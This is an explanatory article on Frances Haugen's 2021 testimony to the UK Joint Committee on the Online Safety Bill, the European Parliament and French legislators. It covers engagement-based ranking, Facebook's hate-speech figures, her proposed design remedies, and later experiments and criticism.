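# Frances Haugen's testimony to the UK, European and French parliaments on platform regulation

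## Who Haugen was and what the legislatures were deciding in 2021

Frances Haugen is an American product manager who left Facebook in 2021 and disclosed thousands of pages of its internal documents. In October and November of that year she gave evidence to parliamentary committees in London, Brussels and Paris. Facebook renamed itself Meta on 28 October, between the London and Brussels hearings. Two large laws on online platforms were then in draft, the UK's Online Safety Bill and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). The EU adopted its law in October 2022 and the UK in October 2023. Haugen argued that the main danger was how platforms rank and spread content, and that the law should make companies assess risks, open up their data and design safer products. Much of this was already in the two drafts before she spoke, so any estimate of her influence has to start from those texts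 and each committee's power to change them.

### Haugen's career and disclosures

Haugen studied electrical and computer engineering at Olin College, took an MBA at Harvard, and from 2006 worked as a product manager at large technology companies. She worked on ranking algorithms, which determine what people see first, at Google, Pinterest, Yelp and Facebook, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Frances Haugen*. Facebook recruited her in 2019 as lead product manager for civic misinformation (false claims about elections and public life). In a written statement printed in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), she said she joined because someone close to her had become radicalised online. She later moved to the counter-espionage team, which looked for foreign governments using the platform to spy on people.

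Her first team was part of Civic Integrity, a larger group that worked on the platform's effects on elections. Facebook broke up the group in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, and moved its staff to other departments, where it said the work continued. Haugen told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that she stopped trusting Facebook to spend enough on safety when it broke up the group.

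Before Haugen left Facebook in May 2021, she copied internal research reports, presentations and staff discussions. Her lawyers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, and gave redacted copies of the documents to Congress. The Wall Street Journal (2021) published the first articles, in a series called the Facebook Files, and a consortium of other news organisations began publishing articles based on the redacted copies in October.

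The best-known documents concern Instagram, which Facebook owns. In the company's research, 66% of teenage girls on Instagram and 40% of teenage boys reported "negative social comparisons", and 52% of the girls affected blamed images related to beauty. These are self-reports, so they cannot show how much of the harm Instagram caused. Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, told senators that the research was "not a bombshell". Other documents covered how well Facebook's automated systems caught harmful material and how its products contributed to the spread of divisive messages.

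On 5 October 2021 Haugen told a US Senate subcommittee that Facebook repeatedly resolved conflicts between its profits and users' safety in favour of profit. She asked Congress to start with full access to company data for outside researchers, arguing that privacy rules and changes to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, would not be enough.

### How engagement-based ranking works

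Facebook's main feed uses engagement-based ranking rather than simply showing posts in the order people publish them. For each post a user might see, software predicts the chance that the user will like it, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each chance by a weight the company sets and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals go to the top.

Suppose a user's feed has room for one more post, either a cousin's baby photo or an angry claim about a local school.

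| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a reshare | Score if every reaction counts 1 | Score if comments and reshares count 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby photo | 40% | 2% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Angry claim | 10% | 8% | 4% | 0.22 | 1.30 |

With equal weights, the photo scores higher. If comments and reshares count ten times as much as a like, the angry claim scores much higher, even though the posts and the user's habits are the same. The score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, and a comment calling it a lie raises the score as much as one agreeing with it.

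Facebook made roughly this kind of change in January 2018, under the name "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that the feed would favour what friends and family share over material from publishers and brands, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). He cited research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for people's well-being, as the Columbia Journalism Review later recalled. But *Facebook edits feeds to bring less news, more sharing* (Ortutay, 2018) described the new feed as one that would highlight the posts users were most likely to engage with, which is a different aim, since family quarrels also produce engagement.

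Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that year that a post that started arguments about race had done very well, while news videos and articles on self-care and animals struggled. The Wall Street Journal pointed out that BuzzFeed depended on viral posts and so had its own interest in the matter. The internal memos are better evidence, because Facebook's own researchers wrote them. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's summary of the reporting on them, the change did nothing to improve users' well-being. Facebook stood by its decision, saying that partisan divisions had their own history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* (2021).

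### The UK draft of May 2021

The UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published the *Draft Online Safety Bill* on 12 May 2021. The bill placed duties of care, legal obligations to protect users from harm, on search engines and on services that carry users' posts. It also applied to foreign companies whose services had links with the UK. Every service had to deal with illegal content, and services that children were likely to use also had to protect them from lawful but harmful content. "Category 1" services, which the government described as high-risk and high-reach, had further duties concerning adults.

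Each set of duties in the draft began with a risk assessment, which already covered much of Haugen's subject. Clause 7 required a company to take account of its algorithms and of how easily, quickly and widely content could spread. The company also had to examine whether its design, including its business model, raised or lowered the risk, and to carry out a new assessment before any significant change to the design. For children, it had to consider different age groups separately. If such a law had been in force in 2018, Facebook would probably have had to assess the "meaningful social interactions" change before making it. The draft required companies to keep a written record of these assessments but not to publish them.

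The duties that followed were strongest for illegal content. Companies had to take proportionate steps to reduce the risks they had found, limit the presence and spread of the kinds of illegal content that ministers designated as priorities, and remove illegal posts quickly once they knew of them. Children's services had to keep children from encountering the most harmful material, which ministers would define later in regulations.

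The draft's protections for adults were much weaker. It defined legal but harmful content as content carrying a material risk of significant physical or psychological impact on "an adult of ordinary sensibilities", and allowed for risk arising from how far a post spread. Yet a Category 1 company only had to state in its terms of service how it would deal with such content and apply those terms consistently. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, described its role as holding companies to account for how they address these problems. The government's memorandum, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Home Office's *Online Safety Bill*, described a duty to "tackle" legal but harmful content. That overstates the clause, because on a plain reading a company could have announced that it would leave such content alone and still have complied.

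The definitions were also based on harm to individuals. The draft contained no separate duty to assess damage to elections or public debate, although it required Ofcom to set up an advisory committee on disinformation.

Under the draft bill, Ofcom could demand any information it needed for its online safety work, commission reports from outside experts, inspect premises and require people to attend interviews. A company that knowingly gave it false information would commit an offence. Ofcom could fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. In serious cases it could ask a court to make payment firms, search engines or advertising networks withdraw their services from an offending platform. The draft also included criminal liability for senior managers who failed to comply with information requests, but this would apply only if ministers later brought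 it into force.

The largest services would also have to publish annual transparency reports. Ofcom would choose the contents from a list that included how harmful content spread and how many users had probably encountered it. Clause 101 would require Ofcom to report, within two years, on how far independent researchers could get information from platforms and what stood in their way, but the bill gave researchers no right to data.

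The duties did not cover paid-for advertisements, so a fraudulent investment offer would count as regulated content if a user posted it but not if the same user paid the platform to run it as an advertisement. The draft also excluded material from recognised news publishers, including full articles and links that ordinary users shared. The BBC and licensed broadcasters qualified automatically. Other outlets needed, among other things, news as their principal purpose, editorial control, a complaints procedure, a UK address and a standards code, which they could write themselves. The exclusion freed platforms from safety duties over news, but they could still remove or demote it. A separate clause offered some protection against this by requiring Category 1 services to take the importance of journalistic content into account in their decisions and give journalists a fast route of complaint.

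### The Commission's DSA proposal of December 2020

The EU text was five months older. The European Commission's *Single Market For Digital Services (Digital Services Act)*, dated 15 December 2020, set rules for online intermediaries of all sizes and reserved the heaviest for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It left the definition of illegal content to other laws and had no category like the British one for content harmful to adults. It dealt with lawful but harmful material mainly through rules on systemic risk.

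Article 26 would require the largest platforms to assess three kinds of risk at least once a year. The first was the spread of illegal content. The second was negative effects on certain fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and the rights of the child. The third was intentional manipulation of the service, for example with fake accounts, that could affect public health, minors, civic debate, elections or public security. Platforms would also have to consider how their recommender systems, the software that ranks and suggests content, influenced these risks.

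The word "intentional" created a gap in the article's coverage of the harm Haugen would describe. A feed might spread anger because its designers had weighted comments heavily, without anyone manipulating it. The article would cover the resulting damage to public debate only if it also involved illegal content or harmed one of the listed rights.

Under the proposal, a platform that found a risk would have to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against it, such as changing its recommender systems. Every year an independent auditor, paid by the platform, would check whether it had met its obligations. A platform that received a poor opinion would have one month to set out what it would change or justify changing nothing. It would also have to publish its risk assessment and the audit report, but could remove confidential passages if it sent regulators the full version. The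 proposal already required more openness than the British draft.

The proposal's rules on ranking were modest. Platforms had to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The text also referred to at least one option that did not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like, and users had to be able to switch between options easily. The proposal did not make that option the default or prohibit ranking by engagement. A separate article covered advertising, which the UK had left out, and required a public archive of advertisements showing who paid for each one and which groups it targeted.

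Article 31 gave outside researchers a right to access platform data, but only if they belonged to academic institutions, were independent of commercial interests and studied systemic risks. These conditions shut out most journalists and campaign groups. Requests had to go through a national regulator or the Commission. A platform could ask the regulator to amend a request that threatened the security of its service or exposed trade secrets, but it had to propose another way of supplying suitable data. The regulator would then decide.

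### What each forum could do

In London, Haugen testified to the Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill, which could only advise. The two Houses of Parliament set it up in July 2021, with six members from each House and a deadline of 10 December for its report. It could summon witnesses and documents but could not amend the draft. Ministers would consider its recommendations before deciding what to put in the bill they introduced. The committee could still influence the bill, since the government could change the draft without first losing a vote.

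She also gave evidence late in the inquiry, on 25 October. By then the committee had received close to 200 written submissions, including one from Facebook. It had heard from Laura Edelson, a researcher at New York University, and Guillaume Chaslot, the founder of AlgoTransparency, on 14 October, and from Sophie Zhang, another former Facebook employee, on 18 October. The committee had also resolved in September to visit Brussels to discuss the DSA, and on the day Haugen testified both Houses gave it permission to travel abroad.

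The European Parliament could change the law itself. Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each settle a position on the Commission's proposal and then negotiate a common text. The Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee led Parliament's work, and its rapporteur, the Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose, was in charge of drafting Parliament's position. She presented a draft report on 21 June 2021, and members had tabled 2,297 amendments to the DSA by the time the committee invited Haugen, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Facebook Files*.

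At that point the committee planned to vote on 8 November, the same day as the hearing. By the time Parliament issued its notice, *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen testifies in Parliament on 8 November* (European Parliament, 2021), the date of the vote was open again, and the committee was to use her evidence in its work before the vote. With so many amendments already proposed, a witness was more likely to affect which of them survived than to add a completely new idea.

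The French committees had no DSA text of their own to amend. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that the new rules would apply directly across the EU once adopted, so France would not write a national version. Members of the National Assembly and the Senate could question Haugen, pass non-binding resolutions and press their own government. That government had some influence over the DSA because France had a seat in the Council and would chair its meetings from January 2022.

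Haugen's hearings in autumn 2021 were:

- **5 October:** US Senate subcommittee on consumer protection, Washington
- **25 October:** Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill, London
- **8 November:** European Parliament, Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee with other committees, Brussels
- **10 November:** National Assembly and Senate, Paris

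## What Haugen told the UK Parliament in October 2021

On 25 October, Haugen gave evidence in person to the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, chaired by the Conservative MP Damian Collins. Her answers are at Q154 to Q192 of the committee's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). She said at the start that Facebook had never set out to favour divisive posts, and that they spread as a side effect of engagement-based ranking. She said this ranking amplifies extreme content and concentrates it on a small part of the public (Q154).

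Haugen was concerned that averages hide how concentrated harmful content is among users. Facebook could truthfully report that hate made up a tiny share of its content while a few per cent of users saw it constantly. The company had software that divided Americans into communities by the pages and groups they used, and she said that 4% of these communities received 80% of the misinformation (Q165).

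She blamed large groups for much of the problem. She said a group with half a million members might produce 1,000 posts a day, and ranking puts only the three most likely to provoke a reaction in a given member's feed (Q155). She estimated that groups supplied about 60% of what people saw in the main feed, but said this was from memory and she had no document for it.

Haugen argued that Facebook's advertising prices subsidised hate. Facebook charges less for advertisements that it expects people to respond to (Q159), and Haugen said the company's research had repeatedly found anger easier to provoke than compassion. Suppose an angry campaign and a calm one each offer £1 per click. If the angry one gets four clicks per 100 views and the calm one gets one, Facebook earns £4 from the first and £1 from the second, so the calm campaign would have to offer £4 per click to compete for the same space.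 Haugen gave the committee no price data, and asked for a law requiring platforms to disclose what advertisers pay.

On several points Haugen declined to claim more than her evidence showed. She knew of no research showing that Facebook favoured the left or the right (Q158), and had seen no document in which the company explicitly tried to make its products more addictive (Q169). When the Scottish National Party MP John Nicolson asked whether Facebook was evil, she called it negligent (Q167).

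### The 97% figure

Collins began by saying that Facebook claimed to remove 97% of the hate speech it found. Haugen replied that Facebook's software had found about 97% of the hate speech the company removed before any user reported it. According to the documents she had seen, Facebook removed 3% to 5% of all hate speech (Q154).

A hypothetical platform has 1,000 hateful posts. It removes 40, of which software found 39. The remaining 960 are among 1.92 million posts, all with the same number of views.

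| What the company measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of removed posts that software found | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
| Share of hateful posts that the company removed | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| Hateful posts as a share of everything still online | 960 of 1.92 million | 0.05% |

The last row matters because Facebook preferred the 0.05% figure. Antigone Davis, its head of safety, gave evidence on 28 October. The Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) for that day contains her answers. Collins asked her several times what share of the hate speech on Facebook its software found. Each time she answered that hate speech had fallen to 0.05% of the platform, and she then said that she did not have the number he wanted and would follow up (Q222). As the table shows, her figure doesn't contradict Haugen's. The 3%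 to 5% is an estimate, since nobody can count the hateful posts that everyone has missed, but Davis did not give a different estimate.

### Slowing the platform down

Haugen complained that people had described her as wanting more censorship. Most of the remedies she proposed were content-neutral design changes, which work without judging what a post says.

Her main example was a limit on resharing (Q161). Alice posts something, Bob reshares it, Carol reshares it from Bob, and it reaches Dan. The share button no longer works for Dan, so he has to copy and paste the post to pass it on. He can still say whatever he likes. Haugen said that this limit would do as much against misinformation as Facebook's entire outside fact-checking programme, and that it would work in every language. She estimated that Facebook would lose about 1% of its growth (Q178). In some countries reshares made up 35%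 of the feed, which helps explain why Facebook was reluctant.

Haugen wanted to require groups above a certain size, perhaps 10,000 members, to find their own moderators and check every post (Q155–156). This is content-neutral only from the platform's side, because the moderators would still have to judge posts. She mainly wanted to slow groups down, since a group that has to read every post first can't publish thousands a day.

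She also wanted feeds built around friends and family, which she said would contain less hate and misinformation without anyone having to remove posts. She praised the old chronological feeds and guessed that people would view 20% less content if those feeds returned (Q191). But she conceded that a chronological feed would be unpleasant if groups of 500,000 people still filled it with posts (Q161).

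Facebook already had some tools of this kind, which it called "break-glass measures" and used in emergencies. Before the 2020 US election, it identified about 20 settings to change. One boosted live video 600-fold, when 60-fold was an option. According to Haugen, most of the changes were still off at 5 pm on 6 January 2021, the day of the attack on the US Capitol (Q178). She thought such settings should be normal.

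Haugen's case for these measures relied heavily on the point that hate-detection software has to be trained separately for each language, while a limit on resharing needs no such training. She said that Facebook supported only two of the six languages spoken in Ethiopia (Q177). She also said that in one language, which she believed was an Arabic dialect, it wrongly labelled 76% of counterterrorism content as terrorism (Q165).

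### What she asked of the Bill

The draft Bill already required risk assessments. Haugen wanted it to set a standard for them, because she was sure that Facebook would otherwise submit a bad assessment (Q161, Q173). She also wanted the regulator to collect reports of harm from the public, put them to the company, demand a plan for each and go back to the company if the plan was poor. She agreed with the Labour MP Darren Jones that the way the company was organised also needed scrutiny. She said that at Facebook, the people who defined harmful content and the people who dealt with governments reported to the same executive (Q181).

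Haugen also wanted to make segmented analysis compulsory, which would mean measuring exposure to harm separately for different groups of users (Q165). If 95 users see one self-harm post a month and five see 200, the average is about 11, which describes none of them. To protect privacy, Facebook could number the groups instead of labelling them by age or race. Haugen, who had founded the project that built this system, said the company could produce the figures immediately.

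She also asked for a public list of Facebook's integrity systems, the software and staff that detect harmful content, showing which languages each one covered and how well it worked. She suspected that systems trained on American English missed threats and insults in British English (Q154). She said platforms should publish samples of posts with the scores their software gave them, so that outsiders could find the errors. Haugen said Facebook had told a government contact that it did not track self-harm content, and that a published list would at least let the public ask why not.

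Her most ambitious request was for a firehose, a continuous feed of widely seen content for outside researchers. Twitter released about 10% of public tweets this way, and she thought the company behaved better because people were watching (Q157). Facebook's version would include posts from private groups once enough people had seen them, perhaps 10,000 or 25,000. It would also show which group a post came from and who was most exposed to it (Q180). Jim Knight, a Labour peer, had asked how a regulator could see into private groups. Haugen answered that something 25,000 people have seen isn't private, and that users are in more danger if they believe it is. That is a reasonable warning to users but a weaker reason to give their posts to thousands of researchers. She did not say how the feed would protect someone who had confided in a large support group.

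Three of her requests concerned the Bill's scope:

- **Societal harm:** she called its omission "a grave danger to democracy" (Q158).
- **Paid advertisements:** ranking by engagement affected them as much as ordinary posts (Q159).
- **Legal but harmful content:** without it the Bill would do much less, especially for children (Q180).

The last of these fits poorly with her preference for content-neutral measures, because someone has to decide which legal posts are harmful before a company can assess the risk from them. The company could then respond by changing its design rather than deleting posts, but she did not say this explicitly.

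Haugen had doubts about the draft Bill's exemption for journalism, which she later raised in Brussels too. As she understood it, the Bill could treat a blogger like an established newspaper, and a blanket exemption would make the rules ineffective (Q173). The draft was a little stricter than that, because it set conditions for publishers. The Conservative peer Guy Black, who had raised the subject, had the opposite worry, that software would suppress legitimate reporting.

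Haugen opposed requiring platforms to demand real names. She said such a rule would endanger survivors of domestic abuse, and people could evade it by pretending to be in a country without digital identity checks. She also said Facebook already knew a great deal about its supposedly anonymous users and could do more to help investigators (Q171–172).

Haugen used the hearing to correct a Telegraph report about end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. She said she supported such encryption and used it daily, in a product whose code anyone could inspect. She was concerned that nobody could check Facebook's version, and that Facebook, unlike the service she used, had a directory where strangers could look up 14-year-olds or Uighurs in Bangkok (Q187).

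Asked about criminal sanctions for executives, Haugen said they act "like gasoline on the law", strengthening whatever is in it, including the mistakes. She would not endorse them until she knew what the final Bill said (Q177).

### Facebook's answers and other criticism

Davis appeared by video link with Chris Yiu, Facebook's public policy director for northern Europe. They welcomed the Bill, a regulator and the principle of risk assessments. In its written evidence, Facebook had described the draft as in many respects an attempt at a systems-based framework, which it preferred to rules on individual pieces of content. Haugen wanted much the same kind of law, but she and Facebook disagreed about how the company's systems behaved and how much outsiders should see.

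Davis denied that Facebook amplified hate (Q211). She said its ranking used thousands of signals, some of which pushed down harmful material such as sensational headlines and posts that fact-checkers had marked as false, and that those posts could rise without the algorithm (Q210). She also said the 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" had cut time on the platform by about 50 million hours a day, and she offered this as evidence that Facebook did not simply chase attention (Q216). Haugen had said Facebook made the change because users were posting less and it needed them to produce more for others to read (Q160). Both accounts could be true, since people can spend less time on a site and still post and comment more.

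Collins reminded Davis, Facebook's head of safety, of a Wall Street Journal report that 60% of people who joined extremist groups on Facebook had done so on Facebook's recommendation. Davis said she did not have the report in front of her. This was a poor answer from someone in her position, because the finding came from Facebook's own research.

Davis objected to requiring a new risk assessment before every product change because she feared it would also slow down safety improvements. She suggested periodic assessments instead (Q214). She called criminal liability for directors "a pretty serious step" and was not sure it was necessary (Q209). Yiu argued against adding paid advertisements to the Bill, saying that the government was already reviewing advertising rules and that the Bill needed to stay focused (Q220). Davis supported access for researchers if a regulator set privacy rules, but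 defended Facebook's decision to stop a New York University project that had collected advertising data from volunteers (Q213, Q215).

The sharpest dispute over evidence was about teenagers. Nicolson asked Haugen what percentage of British teenagers who wanted to kill themselves traced the desire to Instagram, and she recalled 12% or 13% (Q166). The figure covers only teenagers who reported such thoughts. If 100 teenagers in a survey of 1,000 had them, then at 13%, 13 would blame Instagram, or 1.3% of everyone surveyed. Nicolson worded his question carefully, but the figure is easy to misquote as 13% of all teenagers.

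Davis told the committee that these surveys "were not causal studies". She said teenage girls in the US found Instagram more helpful than harmful on 11 of 12 difficult issues, with body image as the exception (Q200). AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, also reports the objection that the research established no causal link with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The objection is sound, because these surveys are self-reports too, but it applies equally to the girls who said Instagram helped them.

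Daniel Castro, vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, called Haugen "a very effective activist" and not a real whistleblower in ITIF's *Frances Haugen or How to Make a Career as a Whistleblower* (2021). He also doubted that her revelations were as conclusive as her supporters believed. Large technology companies partly fund ITIF, according to the same page, and ITIF's *Our Supporters*, a more recent list, includes Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Haugen also had backing from Luminate, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, which helped pay for her team's travel and communications, according to the Taipei Times (2021).

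Castro made his more substantial argument after Haugen's Senate hearing, in a statement published by ITIF (2021). He said that legislators should stop "blaming the algorithm" and work with platforms to find and remove harmful content quickly. Haugen thought this approach had failed, and Castro's statement does not answer her figures on how little harmful content Facebook's software caught.

### What experiments found about her remedies

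Academics working with Meta had already tested two changes close to the ones Haugen proposed, though they did not publish the results until 2023. Around the 2020 election, they randomly assigned consenting American users to have their feeds changed for three months.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some of whom got a chronological feed instead of the usual ranking. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, as Haugen would have predicted. On Facebook, they saw far fewer uncivil posts, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Their political polarisation did not change detectably.

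The rise in untrustworthy content supports Davis's point that ranking also suppresses bad material. It is weaker evidence against Haugen's full proposal, because the experiment left large groups and pages in the feed, the combination she had warned about.

In a companion study, *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023), the same team removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. These users saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, which fits Haugen's account of how misinformation spreads. They also knew less about the news by the end of the study, a drawback she had not mentioned. The researchers again found no significant effect on polarisation.

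Neither experiment could show what would happen if Facebook changed everyone's feed. Participants whose feeds had no reshares still had friends who saw them, and publishers had no reason to write differently for a few thousand people. The limit Haugen proposed was also milder than removing every reshare. All the participants were in the US, where by her account Facebook's safety systems were strongest, so the results are weak evidence about Ethiopia.

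The experiment's timing later caused a dispute. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist et al., 2024) estimates that emergency changes Facebook made to its ranking in early November 2020, during the experiment, cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by at least 24%. The random comparison is still valid for those months, since both groups used Facebook at the same time, but the ordinary feed contained less misinformation than usual. The chronological feed might have looked better against Facebook's normal ranking. The drop is also evidence for Haugen's view that Facebook could choose to reduce misinformation by changing its settings.

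Later research on Twitter (now X) also supports her diagnosis. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for users with those a chronological feed would have shown them. The ranking favoured angry posts and hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

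Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) then tested whether such posts change feelings, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts warmed users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount. This is the clearest evidence that ranking can affect polarisation. But because the extension selected posts by their content, the study supports Haugen's diagnosis better than her content-neutral remedy.

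*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why the Facebook experiments detected so little. The researchers randomly assigned American X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from chronological to ranked moved towards conservative positions on several issues, though their hostility to the other party did not change significantly. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after the ranking was turned off. Most participants in the Facebook studies had likewise used a ranked feed for years before the researchers removed it.

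## What she told the European Parliament and French legislators in November 2021

On 8 November, two weeks after the London hearing, Haugen spent about three hours answering questions from the European Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee and five other committees. *‘Create a game changer for the world’* (Walt, 2021) reported that she added few new details to what she had said in Washington and London. That is fair for her account of Facebook's conduct, but her advice on the law was newer because she was discussing a different draft law with people who could amend it.

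Haugen gave one new figure in Brussels. In London she had said that angry advertisements cost less than calm ones, without giving prices. According to Euronews, she told the European Parliament that divisive campaigns were "five to ten times" cheaper, and that Facebook had known since at least 2018 that European parties used polarising content to reach more people. Facebook denied putting profit first. Monika Bickert, its head of global policy management, wrote before the hearing that the company had "always had the commercial incentive to remove harmful content", according to DW's *Facebook whistleblower to EU* (2021). That doesn't answer Haugen's point about prices. Even if advertisers avoid a platform full of abuse, the platform may still sell angry advertisements cheaply because people click on them.

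### What she wanted the DSA to say

Haugen told the committees that the DSA could become a "global gold standard" and inspire other countries, provided it was strong on transparency, oversight and enforcement, according to the European Parliament's *Frances Haugen to MEPs*. She praised the DSA's content-neutral approach. Most of her advice was about how a company might escape the rules.

Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal MEP, asked whether it was sensible to leave Facebook in charge of reducing its own risks. Haugen answered that auditors paid by Facebook, as the draft proposed, would want to be rehired and would probably be less thorough (Rogal, 2021, *EU’s Digital Services Act has potential to be a global gold standard*).

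She also doubted that national regulators could do the work. She guessed that only 200 or 300 people in the world understood ranking systems as deeply as she did, and advised MEPs to consult former employees of companies like Facebook and Google. According to Agence Europe's *DSA, Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen insists on a ‘dynamic and evolving’ system*, she said companies often train these experts on the job, so 27 countries could not each assemble a capable team. The argument for pooling experts holds even if the true number is several times higher. When she returned to the committee in May 2022, she asked for money to train tens of thousands of people, as Agence Europe's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen calls on EU* reported.

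Haugen wanted an identifiable person to answer for each change to a platform's systems. According to Parliament's summary, she asked for individuals rather than committees, while Agence Europe reports that she would also accept a named group. For example, if harassment rose after a company doubled the weight of comments in its ranking, a record of who approved the change would let a regulator ask that manager what the company's researchers had warned beforehand. Requiring a named person is milder than the criminal penalties she had declined to endorse in London, though it would make such penalties easier to apply.

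She also asked MEPs to ban dark patterns, which are deceptive interface designs such as a privacy setting hidden behind several screens. She urged governments to protect whistleblowers in technology companies.

Her broadest request was for the DSA to cover everything that breaks a platform's own terms and conditions, as well as illegal content. A regulator could then hold Facebook to its own rules on health misinformation even where the false claims were legal, but companies would also have a reason to shorten their rules.

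### Trade secrets and the media exemption

Haugen opposed a broad exemption for trade secrets because Facebook would call everything a trade secret, according to EU Reporter's *Facebook whistleblower outlines three areas*. The Commission's draft exemption was narrower, because a regulator would rule on each objection. But the platform could still object to every request, and the regulator would have to judge claims about systems that only the company fully understood. Her argument is stronger for data such as the number of teenagers who had seen self-harm posts, which would be of little use to a competitor, than for the exact weights in a ranking formula, which a competitor could copy.

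Supporters of a media exemption wanted to amend the Commission's draft to stop platforms from removing or demoting news publishers' content. Haugen told MEPs that "every modern disinformation campaign will exploit news media channels", and that the law might make it illegal for platforms to respond, according to Silicon Republic's *Frances Haugen tells MEPs EU digital law could be ‘global gold standard’* (2021). A campaign could set up a website with a newspaper's name, fill it with copied local news and claim the exemption. Facebook would then have to let the site's false stories spread, even if it could limit the same stories when an ordinary user posted them.

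Publishers reasonably feared that a platform might bury accurate reporting by mistake or for political reasons. The EU later gave them some protection in the European Media Freedom Act, which entered into force in 2024. Under Article 18, outlets can declare themselves to be media. Before restricting these outlets' content for breaking its terms, a very large platform must give them reasons and 24 hours' notice. It must also prioritize their complaints.

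EU DisinfoLab (2026), which opposes extending this arrangement to other EU law, argues that little prevents sham outlets from declaring themselves media. Haugen described the same danger, but the organisation gives no figures for how often it happens. It says nobody has produced data showing whether the publishers' fear is justified. It considers special protection unnecessary because the DSA lets all users appeal, and platforms reversed 50 million moderation decisions in two years. But so many reversals also suggest that platforms make a large number of mistakes, as publishers complain.

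### How MEPs replied

Christel Schaldemose, the rapporteur, called the hearing "timely" and spoke of taking back control from large technology companies. In the European Parliament's *Facebook-Hinweisgeberin hat vor dem Europäischen Parlament ausgesagt* (2021), she said platforms should assess the risk of every algorithm and every change to one. She also wanted recommender systems to profile users only at their clear and informed request. The Commission had proposed only that users be given an option without profiling. According to EU Reporter, Schaldemose said the revelations would affect the DSA, but she did not say which provisions she would change because of them.

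Other members also saw support in her testimony for what they already wanted. Anna Cavazzini, who chaired the Internal Market committee, said in a statement after the hearing that users should be able to choose between chronological and ranked feeds. Andreas Schwab, the German conservative in charge of the companion Digital Markets Act, urged the Commission to hurry with a law on political advertising.

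Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said people like her had argued for years that Facebook spread polarising content more than other content, but had lacked evidence until Haugen came forward. She told Walt that technology companies were steering lawmakers towards the issue of hate speech to keep them away from data collection. She called the lobbying "extremely intense" and said that Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, had invited her to dinner.

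Patrick Breyer, the Civil Liberties Committee's rapporteur on the DSA, was much less satisfied with the draft. He said in *Haugen testimony exposes EU‘s unwillingness to take back control* that it gave people no right to anonymity and did not stop companies from recording and exploiting everything people did online. Julia Reda, a former MEP, feared that the DSA would abandon the principle that internet services have only limited liability for what users post, and so threaten free communication. People usually fear this because companies delete too much when the law may punish them for leaving something up. Haugen's request that the law enforce platforms' own terms has this problem, unlike a limit on resharing.

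### EDRi's criticism

The most detailed criticism came from European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of 45 digital rights organisations. In *Platform Regulation* (2021), EDRi agrees with Haugen that removing content faster would not solve the problem, but describes her ideas as those of a data scientist who had spent her career at centralised Silicon Valley companies. It also complains that she rejected interoperability, which would let users of different social networks exchange posts, much as people with different email providers exchange messages.

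Haugen explained her objection most fully in Paris two days later, according to the French Senate's record (Sénat, 2021). She gave the example of posting a photograph of her baby on Facebook when her friends use rival services. Each rival would receive a copy, so she would have to trust all of them, including any that a Russian group might host. If she later deleted the photograph, each service would have to delete it too, and governments would have to audit every server to make sure. She advised senators to think of Facebook as something like a public utility, because people had no real alternative.

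EDRi replies that engineers have already solved the deletion problem in similar settings, though it doesn't name any. It adds that Facebook keeps what users delete, and that anyone can take a screenshot. The screenshot argument is weak, because a friend who copies one picture does less damage than a system that automatically sends every picture to outside companies. But Haugen's example assumes a network that any server may join, and a law could admit only services that meet security and deletion standards. Her objection also doesn't address EDRi's main complaint, that users who dislike Facebook's ranking can't leave without losing contact with their friends.

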